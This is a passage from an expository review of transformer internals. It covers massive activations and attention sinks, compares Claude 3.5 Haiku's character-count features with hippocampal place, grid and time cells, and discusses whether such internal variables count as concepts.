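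The researchers then changed these values in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Setting the massive values to their averages over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing can exaggerate a value's importance, but together the two results show that the model depends on these values being present, not on how they vary slightly between texts.

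### How an MLP block produces them

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block of the second layer adds them to the residual stream. They persist because the following blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end of the network, the MLP block of the 31st layer cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

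An MLP block in these models can produce such values in a single step because it multiplies two projections of its input $h$:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big).$$

The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. At the tokens that acquire massive activations in Llama 2 7B, it changes its input very little. Each output coordinate is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$. In the coordinates that become massive, a single direction $s$, of length 1, dominates this sum:

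$$\text{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\varphi.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\varphi$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a constant for coordinate $k$. The last step holds because normalization gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call this a directional quadratic amplifier. With 4,096 coordinates, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $s$, so $d\cos^2\varphi$ is about 1. A vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.9 gives about 3,300. All the massive coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together, and the constants $\lambda_k$ determine their ratios.

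Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that the assumption about SiLU was approximately true in only one of six models. They found a simpler trigger, a single coordinate of the MLP block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and about 1 or less at the other four.

The researchers also gave this block random vectors not taken from text. Moving a vector's largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They proved that the output still grows with the square of the trigger once the trigger is large, because SiLU then passes some neurons through and switches the others off. In this model, almost all of that growth comes from one of the block's 8,192 neurons.

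### Why almost any first token triggers the amplifier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models in the first position. Depending on the model, 98.4% to 99.9% of the tokens acquired massive activations there, but they rarely did later in a text.

The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1, whatever its query and key. The output of the attention layer is then a fixed matrix times the token's normalized vector $x_1$:

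$$\Big(\sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\Big)\,x_1,$$

where the sum runs over the heads. This matrix turns the first token's vector towards the direction that triggers the amplifier. At later positions, the heads mix in other tokens, so the result depends on the text.

The vectors of such different words presumably end up pointing the same way because the fixed matrix amplifies something that nearly all token vectors have in common. The exceptions fit this explanation, because they are mainly rare characters whose vectors barely moved from their random starting values during training.

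Periods and newlines can reach the same state in a similar way. In the early layers, several heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, regardless of what came before. The heads then apply nearly the same fixed matrices as they do at the first token.

### How normalization turns the values into a constant key

Before each attention layer, normalization rescales a vector $h$ to

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

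Suppose a token has 4,096 coordinates, two of them at 3,000 and the rest near 1. The vector's length is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 3{,}000^2 + 4{,}094 \times 1^2} \approx 4{,}243,$$

and $\sqrt{4{,}096}$ is 64, so normalization multiplies every coordinate by 64/4,243, or about 0.015. The two large coordinates become about 45 and the rest about 0.015. If all the coordinates had been near 1, normalization would have left them near 1. The part of the vector that differs from word to word is therefore about 66 times weaker than at an ordinary token.

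If a second token had the same two large values, the cosine similarity between the two tokens' vectors would be about 0.9998, even if their other coordinates were completely unrelated. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured similarities close to 1 between such tokens after the early MLP block, although their vectors had varied before that block.

A head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized vector by its key matrix. In the example, the key is approximately

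$$45\,(w_a + w_b),$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the columns of the key matrix for the two large coordinates. These columns are fixed weights, so the key is nearly the same in every text. A head has a sink if its queries usually match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens. The value vector is nearly constant for the same reason, so the head copies almost the same thing from the sink each time.

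This calculation also suggests why a late block has to cancel the massive activations. The network normalizes the vector once more before predicting the next token, and if the large values were still there, they would make almost everything else the model had computed at that token negligible.

### Sinks without massive activations

To test whether sinks need massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave one token in the first half of a text more than 30% of its attention on average.

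| Version | Largest value | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Same, but inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Each coordinate squashed separately instead of normalized | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Trained only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

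The extra normalization limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. In the third version, no value reaches the threshold of 100, yet nearly as many heads have a sink and perplexity is no worse. Squashing each coordinate separately prevents a large coordinate from shrinking the others, so the constant key in the worked example cannot arise. This model still uses the first token as a sink, so it must mark that token in some other way.

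The last version has much larger values but far fewer sinks, which separates the two phenomena in the opposite direction. The large values don't require a quadratic MLP block either. When the researchers replaced all MLP blocks with attention layers, the largest value still reached 637, building up over several layers.

Gates can also separate massive activations from attention sinks. Rizwan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Kim, Shin and Park found that other gates reduced both in Pythia-410M.

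### Removing the values from a trained model

A model trained without massive activations can learn another way to form sinks, but a model that already relies on them can't do so when a researcher removes them. This could reconcile the training experiments with *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that sinks are a consequence of massive activations. The paper studies the trained model Qwen3-4B, in which massive activations emerge at layer 7 and strong sinks appear in the next layer. At layer 7, the normalization weights and the MLP block together amplify the first token's vector, which from then on points in nearly the same direction for every input.

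Shi, Wang and colleagues weakened this fixed direction by zeroing some of the first token's coordinates before each later attention layer, starting with those that have the largest normalization weights. Zeroing 10% of the coordinates raised the average score on five tests from 64.43% to 64.91%, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.89%. The drop shows how much the trained model depends on this token.

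Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested the link between the values and the sink more directly by holding the three largest coordinates at zero or at a typical value throughout the network. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's share of attention fell from 67.5% to 4.9%. In GPT-2 it stayed at about 55%, and in Pythia-410m it rose from 64.0% to 71.3%, so the sinks in these two models do not depend on the values. All three models still need the values, since holding them fixed increased the loss by at least 4.5, compared with at most 0.18 for random coordinates.

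Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses a normalization that only rescales the vector, while the other two also subtract its average. But the models differ in size and training data too, and the test used only eight texts. GPT-2's sink depends on the position vector of the first token, which may give the heads another constant to match.

Hybrid models replace most attention layers with linear attention, which uses less computation and summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations in these models peak just before each remaining full-attention layer. When the researchers trained models with that layer at a different depth, the peak moved with it, which indicates that the activations support full attention. With more full-attention layers,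 the peaks merge into the long plateau of an ordinary transformer. Removing only the four largest values before each full-attention layer reduced average accuracy by 21.9% to 63.6% relative to the intact model.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues nevertheless describe massive activations as an artifact of the standard design, because models trained without them perform just as well. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) takes the opposite view, because small models given a separate, protected channel for their answers formed the same kind of outlier inside that channel. The two results are compatible, since a standard model may use the values even though another design can do without them.

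### Why training makes the values so large

In the normalization example, doubling the two large values from 3,000 to 6,000 would leave them at about 45 after normalization. The other coordinates would shrink from 0.015 to 0.0075, but they were already negligible. The effect on the model's output therefore does little to explain why the values grow so large during training.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients, the error signals that training sends backwards through the network. If token $t$ gives the sink a weight of $a_t$ and receives a gradient $g_t$ at the head's output, the sink's value vector receives

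$$\sum_t a_t\,g_t.$$

A sink that gets 90% of the attention from 1,000 tokens can therefore accumulate as much gradient as 900 tokens, if their gradients point the same way. In the models the researchers measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Backpropagation through normalization shrinks a gradient roughly in proportion to the length of the token's vector. Massive activations make the sink's vector very long, so less of the excess gradient reaches earlier layers.

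To test this, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients through the sink's value vectors while training a 300-million-parameter model, but left the computation from input to output unchanged. The massive activations became much smaller, while the sinks largely remained. This is strong evidence that the gradients contribute to the activations' growth. It also means sinks can cause massive activations during training, even if the finished model relies on those activations to maintain its sinks.

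Weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every training step, limits the growth. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained small models with different decay rates $\lambda$ and found that the largest value's peak was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so quadrupling the decay rate would roughly halve the peak. Without weight decay, the value did not peak during the period they observed. The 7-billion-parameter model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues fits this pattern, since its largest value reached 12,275 without weight decay.

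### In what sense the values are parameters

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters. A parameter is a number learned in training that stays the same for every text, like the constant $b$ in $y = Wx + b$. The model recomputes massive activations for each text, but their values hardly change. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B, the average was −1,278 and the standard deviation was 15.

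Explicit parameters can take over this role. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head, which did not belong to any token. The model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations.

The character count, by contrast, has to change from token to token. If a researcher replaced it with its average everywhere, the model could no longer use it to tell a nearly full line from a new one.

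The coordinate that holds a massive activation has no fixed meaning and can change with the random seed used in training. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different seeds. In the first, the three largest values were in coordinates 357, 130 and 966, none of which was among the top three in the other two versions.

The text can still affect where massive activations appear. In LLaMA2-7B, a probe could use them to find the first period or newline, but it could recover almost nothing about the preceding sentence from their size, which is nearly constant.

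## Comparison with place, grid, boundary and time cells in the brain

Each of the ten count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active over a limited part of a line, and together they cover all of it. Neuroscientists have found cells in rats' brains that respond to position, distance and elapsed time in a similar way. Most are in the hippocampus, which is critical for learning and memory, and in the neighboring entorhinal cortex. Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells. They also compare the features for the number of characters remaining to boundary cells, but they say the analogies are not perfect.

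### Cells for place, distance and time

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving rats and found some, now called place cells, that fired mainly when the rat was in a particular place. On a narrow track, different place cells fire at successive positions, so the active cells indicate how far along the track the rat is.

Torkel Hafting and colleagues discovered grid cells in the entorhinal cortex in 2005. A grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains that grid cells come in modules. All cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. A single module can't distinguish places that are a whole lattice step apart, but several modules with different spacings can. For example, if a module of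 three cells repeats every three steps along a track and a module of four cells repeats every four, the seven cells together can distinguish 12 positions. A simple place code would need 12 cells to do this.

Boundary vector cells respond to a wall at a certain distance and in a certain direction. Theorists predicted them before Colin Lever and colleagues reported them in rats in 2009. A cell tuned to a wall 10 centimeters to the east is active along a strip beside that wall, whatever the size of the box. According to *The Role of Grid Cells in Reducing Spatial Aliasing* (2026), these cells supply place cells with information about walls.

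Time cells fire one after another during a delay. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* (Cao, Bladon and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which rats explored an object for three seconds and then ran on a treadmill for eight. They then chose between two pots, and the object indicated which one contained a reward. The rats hardly changed position after the first two seconds on the treadmill, so position probably doesn't explain why different cells fired at different moments. The researchers analyzed 131 clear time cells from the 625 neurons they recorded.

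### A transformer that learns a map

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) provides the most formal link between transformers and these cells. It shows that a modified transformer is closely related to the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. Both networks learn to predict the next observation while moving between locations. Suppose a network encounters a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west. It has never gone west from the pig, but the four moves bring it back to where it started, so it should predict the cat.

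TEM represents its location as a vector $g$ and updates it with a learned matrix $W_a$ for each action $a$:

$$g_{t+1} = \sigma(g_t W_a),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. This is path integration, which means updating an estimate of position from one's own movements. Rodents can use it to return home in a roughly straight line without external cues, as *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes.

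TEM also has to remember what it observed at each location. It multiplies every number in $g$ by every number in the observation vector $x$ and stores the products. To predict an observation, it searches this memory with its current location. If retrieval takes a single step without a nonlinearity, and some weightings are constant, the result has nearly the same form as attention:

$$\hat x_{\text{TEM}} = \alpha \sum_{\tau} (g_t \cdot g_\tau)\,x_\tau, \qquad \hat x_{\text{transformer}} = \sum_{\tau} \operatorname{softmax}_\tau\!\left(\frac{e_t \cdot e_\tau}{\sqrt{d}}\right) x_\tau.$$

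Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $e$ is the transformer's position code and $d$ is its number of coordinates. Some learned projections are left out. The parts correspond as follows:

| TEM | Modified transformer |
|---|---|
| Current location | Query |
| Stored locations | Keys |
| Stored observations | Values |
| Path integration | Updating the position code after each action |
| Weights proportional to similarity | Softmax weights |

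The softmax makes retrieval more selective. Suppose a location's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbors and 0 with the opposite corner. Back at the start, TEM retrieves the cat with a weight of 1 and the dog and the pig with weights of 0.5 each. If the transformer's scores are 10, 5, 5 and 0, the cat gets 98.7% of the attention.

After training, some units in the transformer's position code resembled grid cells, and others were active in parallel bands, as some entorhinal cells are. The attention weights resembled place cells. Whittington and colleagues treat each weight as the activity of a neuron that represents one stored memory. Softmax leaves most weights near zero, so each neuron is active only near the location in its memory.

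Ordinary language models lack important parts of this design. Whittington and colleagues computed queries and keys only from the position code and let the network update that code after every action. A language model's queries and keys also depend on the words, and its designers usually fix how positions enter the computation. Whittington and colleagues stress that their argument rests on the mathematical relationship, not on the resemblance between units and cells. They add that people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand language, so a text transformer may correspond better to other parts of the brain. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise calls the analogy functional rather than anatomical.

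In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) looked for map-like representations in 11 ordinary language models. In one experiment, a model read "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". The researchers replaced its vectors at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a similar text about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It therefore represented Beth's role in the family separately from her name, much as TEM separates locations from observations.

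However, a map in TEM's sense gives each item a location, and the relation between any two items follows from their locations. The language models mainly stored links between pairs and combined them when a question required it. Rearranging the position codes hardly changed their answers. Qin and colleagues still call this organization analogous to a cognitive map, but it is less like a set of coordinates than the comparison with grid cells would suggest.

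### Induction heads and human recall

Another formal comparison concerns memory for sequences. When people study a list of words and recall them in any order, remembering one word tends to bring back words studied near it, more often the next word than the previous one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this with a context vector that changes slowly as each word $i$ adds its own input:

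$$t_i = \rho\,t_{i-1} + \beta\,t_i^{\text{in}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps the context's length at 1. If the words' inputs are perpendicular and $\beta$ is 0.7, then $\rho$ is about 0.71. After "key, map, lamp", the weights in the context are 0.7 for "lamp", 0.5 for "map" and 0.36 for "key". Words studied close together therefore have similar contexts. CMR uses the current context as a cue to recall a word.

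*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that CMR can be written as a kind of induction head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. In "A B C D A B", it would promote C. In the version that matches CMR, one head finds the position of the earlier B, and another uses that position to retrieve C. CMR does the same with contexts in place of positions.

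Ji-An and colleagues gave 12 models repeated sequences of random tokens and fitted CMR to the average attention scores at different distances. For the strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.05 to 0.12, compared with about 1 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. In most models, removing the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best reduced the ability to use earlier text more than removing random heads did. But the researchers acknowledge that other properties of these heads could explain the loss, and that CMR may not describe the mechanism in larger models. CMR updates its context recurrently, which transformers can't do in the same way.

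*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) tracks how such effects develop during training and notes that a model's position encoding can affect whether it favors the beginning or end of a text. A human-like recall curve may therefore be partly a result of the position encoding the model's designers chose.

### Place cells or time cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare place cells with features in the residual stream, whereas Whittington and colleagues compare them with attention weights. The formal link to TEM therefore does not support the comparison with count features, which needs separate evidence.

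A count feature may be more like a time cell than a place cell. After a newline, a character count can only rise, just as a sequence of time cells begins with an event and moves in one direction. A rat on a track, by contrast, can turn around. But the count doesn't measure time, because if each token is one step, a long word advances the count further than a short one in the same number of steps.

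Direct tests for time cells in transformers are scarce. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) studies a different architecture, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. *The Other Mind* (2025) identifies neurons in ten open language models that respond more strongly to temporal input than to other input. In several of the models, the average activity of these neurons is lowest at a particular year. But the neurons respond to years named in the text, which is different from tracking how much time or text has passed since an event.

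Boundary cells and characters-remaining features both respond to the distance from a limit. But a rat can see or touch a wall, while Haiku has to infer the limit from earlier lines. Boundary vector cells also respond to direction, which has no equivalent within a line.

### Widening fields and Weber's law

According to Weber's law, the smallest difference that people or animals can detect is a fixed proportion of the quantity. Someone who can just distinguish 10 seconds from 11 would need a difference of 10 seconds at 100. A logarithmic code has this property. If cell $n$ peaks at time $t_n = t_0 b^n$, the gap to the next peak is

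$$t_{n+1} - t_n = (b-1)\,t_n.$$

With $t_0 = 1$ and $b = 2$, the peaks occur at 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The later gaps are longer, so the cells' active periods, or time fields, must widen in proportion to the delay to cover them equally well. The number of cells that peak around time $t$ should fall in proportion to $1/t$.

Cao and colleagues found both patterns. The fields widened by about 0.14 seconds for each second of delay. The number of peaks fell in proportion to $1/t^{0.92}$, and the 95% credible interval for the exponent, 0.73 to 1.11, includes 1, the value expected for a logarithmic code.

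Earlier studies often averaged each cell's activity over many trials, which can make fields look wider than they are. If a cell is active for half a second but starts at a different moment each time, its average activity spreads over a longer period. Cao and colleagues therefore estimated a field for each trial. For 93 of the 131 cells, the variation between trials was larger than the width of the field within a trial.

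This problem could also affect the count features, whose activity Gurnee and colleagues averaged over many tokens with the same true count. If the model's estimate of the count is less accurate late in a line, the averaged response curves will be wider there, even if each feature responds to a narrow range of estimates.

Gurnee and colleagues report that the features' ranges widen as the character count grows, but not whether they widen in proportion to it. A rough calculation suggests that they do not throughout the line. The two features active in the aluminum text cover about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, so their midpoints, 45 and 55, have a ratio of 1.22. If all ten peaks were spaced by this ratio and the last were at 150, the first would be near 25, leaving a large gap at the start of the line, where the features are most precise.

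Widening can also occur without a brain-like mechanism. Averaging in attention heads loses precision as a count grows. The statistics of text may contribute too, because every full line reaches 10 characters but only long lines reach 110. Efficient coding theories predict that a system with limited capacity represents common values more precisely than rare ones.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this idea on numbers, durations and distances named in text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number $n$ was roughly proportional to $1/n^{0.77}$, which should favor a nearly logarithmic code. In Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, logarithmic differences predicted the distances between internal vectors better than linear differences did in every layer of the main analysis. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the logarithmic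 formula explained 83% to 88% of the variance and the linear one 14% to 32%. A logarithmic code therefore does not require biological constraints such as metabolic demands or limits on firing rates, since the models have neither.

But the logarithmic code did not ensure Weber-like behavior. Llama could distinguish quantities that differed by about 20%, a threshold in the human range, while Mistral showed no such threshold. Both models did no better than chance when comparing durations or distances. Changing the represented magnitude affected comparisons mainly in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest.

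### Updating a position and counting again

The brain and Haiku appear to differ most in how they update their estimates. In a well-supported model of a fruit fly's sense of direction, a ring of neurons has a bump of activity that marks the current heading. Other neurons respond to a heading combined with a left or right turn, and their connections back to the ring are shifted in the direction of the turn. When the fly turns right, the right-turn neurons push the bump to the right. Dorrell and Whittington similarly report that, for grid cells, measured connections between two layers of the entorhinal cortex match the shifted pattern that path integration requires.

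In such a circuit, each estimate depends on the previous one. If a researcher moved the bump by 10 degrees and nothing corrected it, all later estimates would be off by 10 degrees. Haiku's first-layer heads estimate the count anew at every token, from the newline and the lengths of recent tokens. Changing the count at one token should therefore affect later counts much less. Some of the change could carry over, because second-layer heads also use first-layer estimates. Gurnee and colleagues do not report testing this.

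Other counters in neural networks are closer to path integration. The recurrent translation network of Shi and colleagues and the list counter that Hasani and colleagues found in the transformer Qwen2.5-7B both largely compute each count from the previous one. Haiku's character count does not seem to work this way.

### Why an efficient code may look like a place cell

Given enough neurons, place cells are the best solution to the very general problem of making neural activity similar for nearby positions and dissimilar for distant ones. Dorrell and Whittington describe a proof of this by Sengupta and colleagues. Firing rates can't be negative, so two patterns of activity have a dot product of zero only if no cell is active in both. Each cell therefore has to be silent outside a limited range of positions.

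This weakens the inference from tuned units to a shared mechanism, especially when the units are dictionary features. The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used allows only non-negative activations and favors few active features, so it may cut any smooth curve into overlapping ranges. Dictionaries of three sizes gave nearly the same ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is perhaps because the start of the line provides a fixed anchor, but all three dictionaries had the same kind of constraint. By contrast, researchers can record a place cell's activity with an electrode without first searching for sparse features.

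The joint activity of many neurons may be the closer match to Haiku's count curve. The activity of a grid module lies on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, and the relations between its cells stay stable across environments and behavioral states. Averages of the residual stream show Haiku's curve directly, so the curve doesn't depend on the dictionary. The torus and the curve are both low-dimensional manifolds, but the torus represents a repeating position in two dimensions, while the curve represents a single quantity with two ends.

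### The dispute over grid cells in artificial networks

Research on grid cells shows that a resemblance can be misleading. Several groups had trained recurrent networks to path-integrate, found grid-like units and concluded that the task produces them. For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 such networks. Most learned to estimate position with an error below 10 centimeters, but few developed even one possible grid-like unit.

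Whether the networks learned grids depended on the output they were trained to produce. Grids did not appear when the output was ordinary coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells with a plain bell-shaped field. They appeared when each simulated cell also had a ring of inhibition around its field, which real place cells lack, but only for particular versions of this output. The width of the simulated fields also determined the spacing of the grid. Results varied with the random seed too. In one search, 1 of 1,086 runs produced clearer grids than the standard setup, but two runs with the same settings and different seeds did not.

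The ratios between periods in a transformer's position encoding can also match those between grid cell spacings by coincidence. In rats, the spacing of one grid module is typically 1.2 to 1.5 times that of the next smaller one. In the original rotary encoding, the periods of neighboring coordinate pairs differ by a factor of 1.33 if a head has 64 coordinates, which is within this range, and by 1.15 if it has 128, which is below it. Designers choose the number of coordinates, so the match is not evidence of a shared origin.

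*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) found grid-like units in a vision network that had no memory and so could not integrate a path over time. The units formed a hexagonal lattice only when the learning rate was low and the size of training updates was strictly limited. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and others concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

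Other researchers see more in common between artificial networks and the brain. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports that predicting the next sensory observation is enough to produce both grid cells and place cells, and compares this objective to next-token prediction. Dorrell and Whittington argue that networks learn grid cells robustly when they have to path-integrate, encode position and satisfy biological constraints such as low, non-negative firing rates. They accept that it is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary.

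The comparison with Haiku avoids one of these problems, since nobody trained the model to reproduce place cells or chose its outputs to favor them. The model's count subspace has also passed causal tests. Grid-cell research shows why such tests matter. When researchers removed a type of receptor from brain regions near the hippocampus of rodents, they disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration. In some trained networks, however, units with band-like fields do the path integration, and the networks can still track position without their grid-like units.

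## Whether bookkeeping variables are concepts, and whether humans have them

A rat navigates using place cells, but that alone does not show that it has a concept of location. Likewise, even a perfect match between place cells and Haiku's count features would not show that the model has a concept of character count. Whether it has one depends on what a concept is, which philosophers dispute.

Two other questions are easy to confuse with this one: whether humans have a word for the variable, and whether human minds compute it.

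### Three senses of a human counterpart

Programmers call a character's place in its line the "column number", and text editors display it. But people rarely count characters as they write, and normally estimate the remaining space by eye. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a birthday card, where the writer can see that a line is running out of room. Most typewriters gave every character the same width, so typists could have counted characters, but they did not need to because a bell rang shortly before the right margin.

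The reverse is true of binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes experiments in which Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random dot pattern, one to each eye. When Julesz shifted part of one copy sideways, people saw that part in front of or behind the rest, but could not explain why. Their visual systems must have measured the shift, though few people know the term "binocular disparity".

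People can remember which of two names came first in a list, and they have words such as "second" for an item's place in it. An attention sink has at most an engineering description, with no everyday name and no established counterpart in the human mind.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people seem to have some concepts that they have no word for and can't easily express. So the lack of a word for a variable doesn't settle whether it is a concept. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the variable plays the role of a concept in the model.

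### Strict tests for concepts

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that concepts must recombine freely, a condition known as the generality constraint. He described the thought that $x$ is $F$ as "the exercise of two separable capacities", one for thinking of $x$ and one for understanding what it is to be $F$ (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, 2003). Someone who can think that Ann is tall and Bob is kind can therefore think that Ann is kind and Bob is tall. Someone with the concept of 42 can likewise think that a line has 42 characters, that a school has 42 pupils, and that 42 is even. An internal state that can only make a line break more or less likely would fail this test.

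Stich's tests concern beliefs, which people can normally report when asked and can combine with almost any other belief to draw a conclusion. He uses the term "subdoxastic" for states that help produce beliefs but lack these properties. Suppose your language system stores a grammatical rule, and you come to believe that if this rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule can't serve as a premise in your reasoning. A linguist who believes the rule will draw the conclusion.

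Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, treats concepts as the freely recombinable elements of deliberate thought. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different categories, but they can do this without an element of deliberate thought that stands for "r". On Shea's definition, such a category is not a concept. Shea uses conscious deliberation to identify the relevant kind of thinking but describes that thinking in terms of representations and their functions, so the definition could in principle apply to a machine even if nobody knows whether the machine is conscious.

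Number estimates in animals are a difficult case. Many animals represent quantities with analog magnitudes, which are internal states that vary with the quantity and become less precise as it grows. Beck (2011) argues in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* that these states violate the generality constraint. Suppose an animal can distinguish two numbers only if the larger is at least 20% greater. It can represent that 10 is less than 13 and that 14 is less than 18, but not that 13 is less than 14. It has states for both 13 and 14 and can compare each with other numbers, but it can't combine the two states in a single comparison.

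One reply is that the animal's states never stood for exact numbers. If they mean something like "roughly 13" and "roughly 14", then the animal lacks elements needed for the thought that exactly 13 is less than exactly 14, and its states may still satisfy the constraint. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey places this approximate sense of number in core cognition, which lies between perception and full conceptual thought.

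Haiku's character count is much like an analog magnitude, including in becoming less precise as it grows. Shea describes magnitude representations as organized but without meaningful parts. Only one value occurs at a time, and the relations between values can be useful in computation. This also describes the count curve, where 42 lies between 41 and 43 but is not made up of a 4 and a 2.

### The case for a liberal definition

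On a more liberal view, a model has a concept of anything it represents and uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar account, in which someone has a concept if they can tell its instances apart from other things or act on them suitably. Haiku meets this standard for character count, since it distinguishes 42 characters from 47 and uses the difference to decide where to break lines.

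The best argument for this view is that experiments can test its claims about concepts, since interventions can show whether a model uses a variable. The view also doesn't make human deliberation the standard for other minds. Animals and infants can respond to objects and quantities in sophisticated ways without language, and a strict definition may deny that they have any concepts.

Gilbert Harman held a comparably liberal view of belief. According to Stich, Harman argued that people use cues such as overlapping surfaces to infer how far away things are. This inference starts from retinal stimulations, so Harman concluded that there is some reason to call even those stimulations beliefs.

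Stich agrees that perception may involve inference but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. The disagreement is about more than words, because if ordinary beliefs differ psychologically from retinal stimulations, anyone who calls both "beliefs" will need a new term for the ordinary ones. The same objection applies to a broad definition of concepts. If every variable a model uses is a concept, researchers still need another word for those that the model can combine freely.

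The liberal view must also require that a concept represent something. Many models need their attention sinks, so a definition based on use alone would count a sink as a concept. Requiring representation excludes sinks, because nothing in the text could make a sink wrong in the way that a character count of 40 is wrong when the line has 42 characters.

The strict view is most convincing when it explains what recombination makes possible. Shea argues that special-purpose systems have useful assumptions built in, and that reasoning with concepts can go beyond those assumptions. Haiku's counting heads appear to rely on such an assumption when they treat "@@" as a place to start measuring. Someone who knows what "@@" means in a list of program changes can recognize that it doesn't mean the same thing in the middle of a sentence about aluminum.

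Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Two Kinds of Concept*, suggests a middle position that distinguishes implicit from explicit concepts. For example, people first have an implicit concept of intentional action, which probably helps them interpret what others do, and later acquire an explicit one. Haiku's character count might be an implicit concept. Shea instead mostly avoids dividing representations into conceptual and nonconceptual ones, because the properties that supposedly separate them often occur independently. For language models too, testing recombination and access separately is more informative than trying to settle whether a representation is a concept.

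### Whether the variables recombine

The order index has the best evidence of free recombination of all the bookkeeping variables, because Feng and Steinhardt's markers often carried over from one task to another. But the index may be better described as a device for combining concepts than as a concept itself. Shea lists such binding devices, which indicate that several elements belong to the same state of affairs, among the properties of language-like thought.

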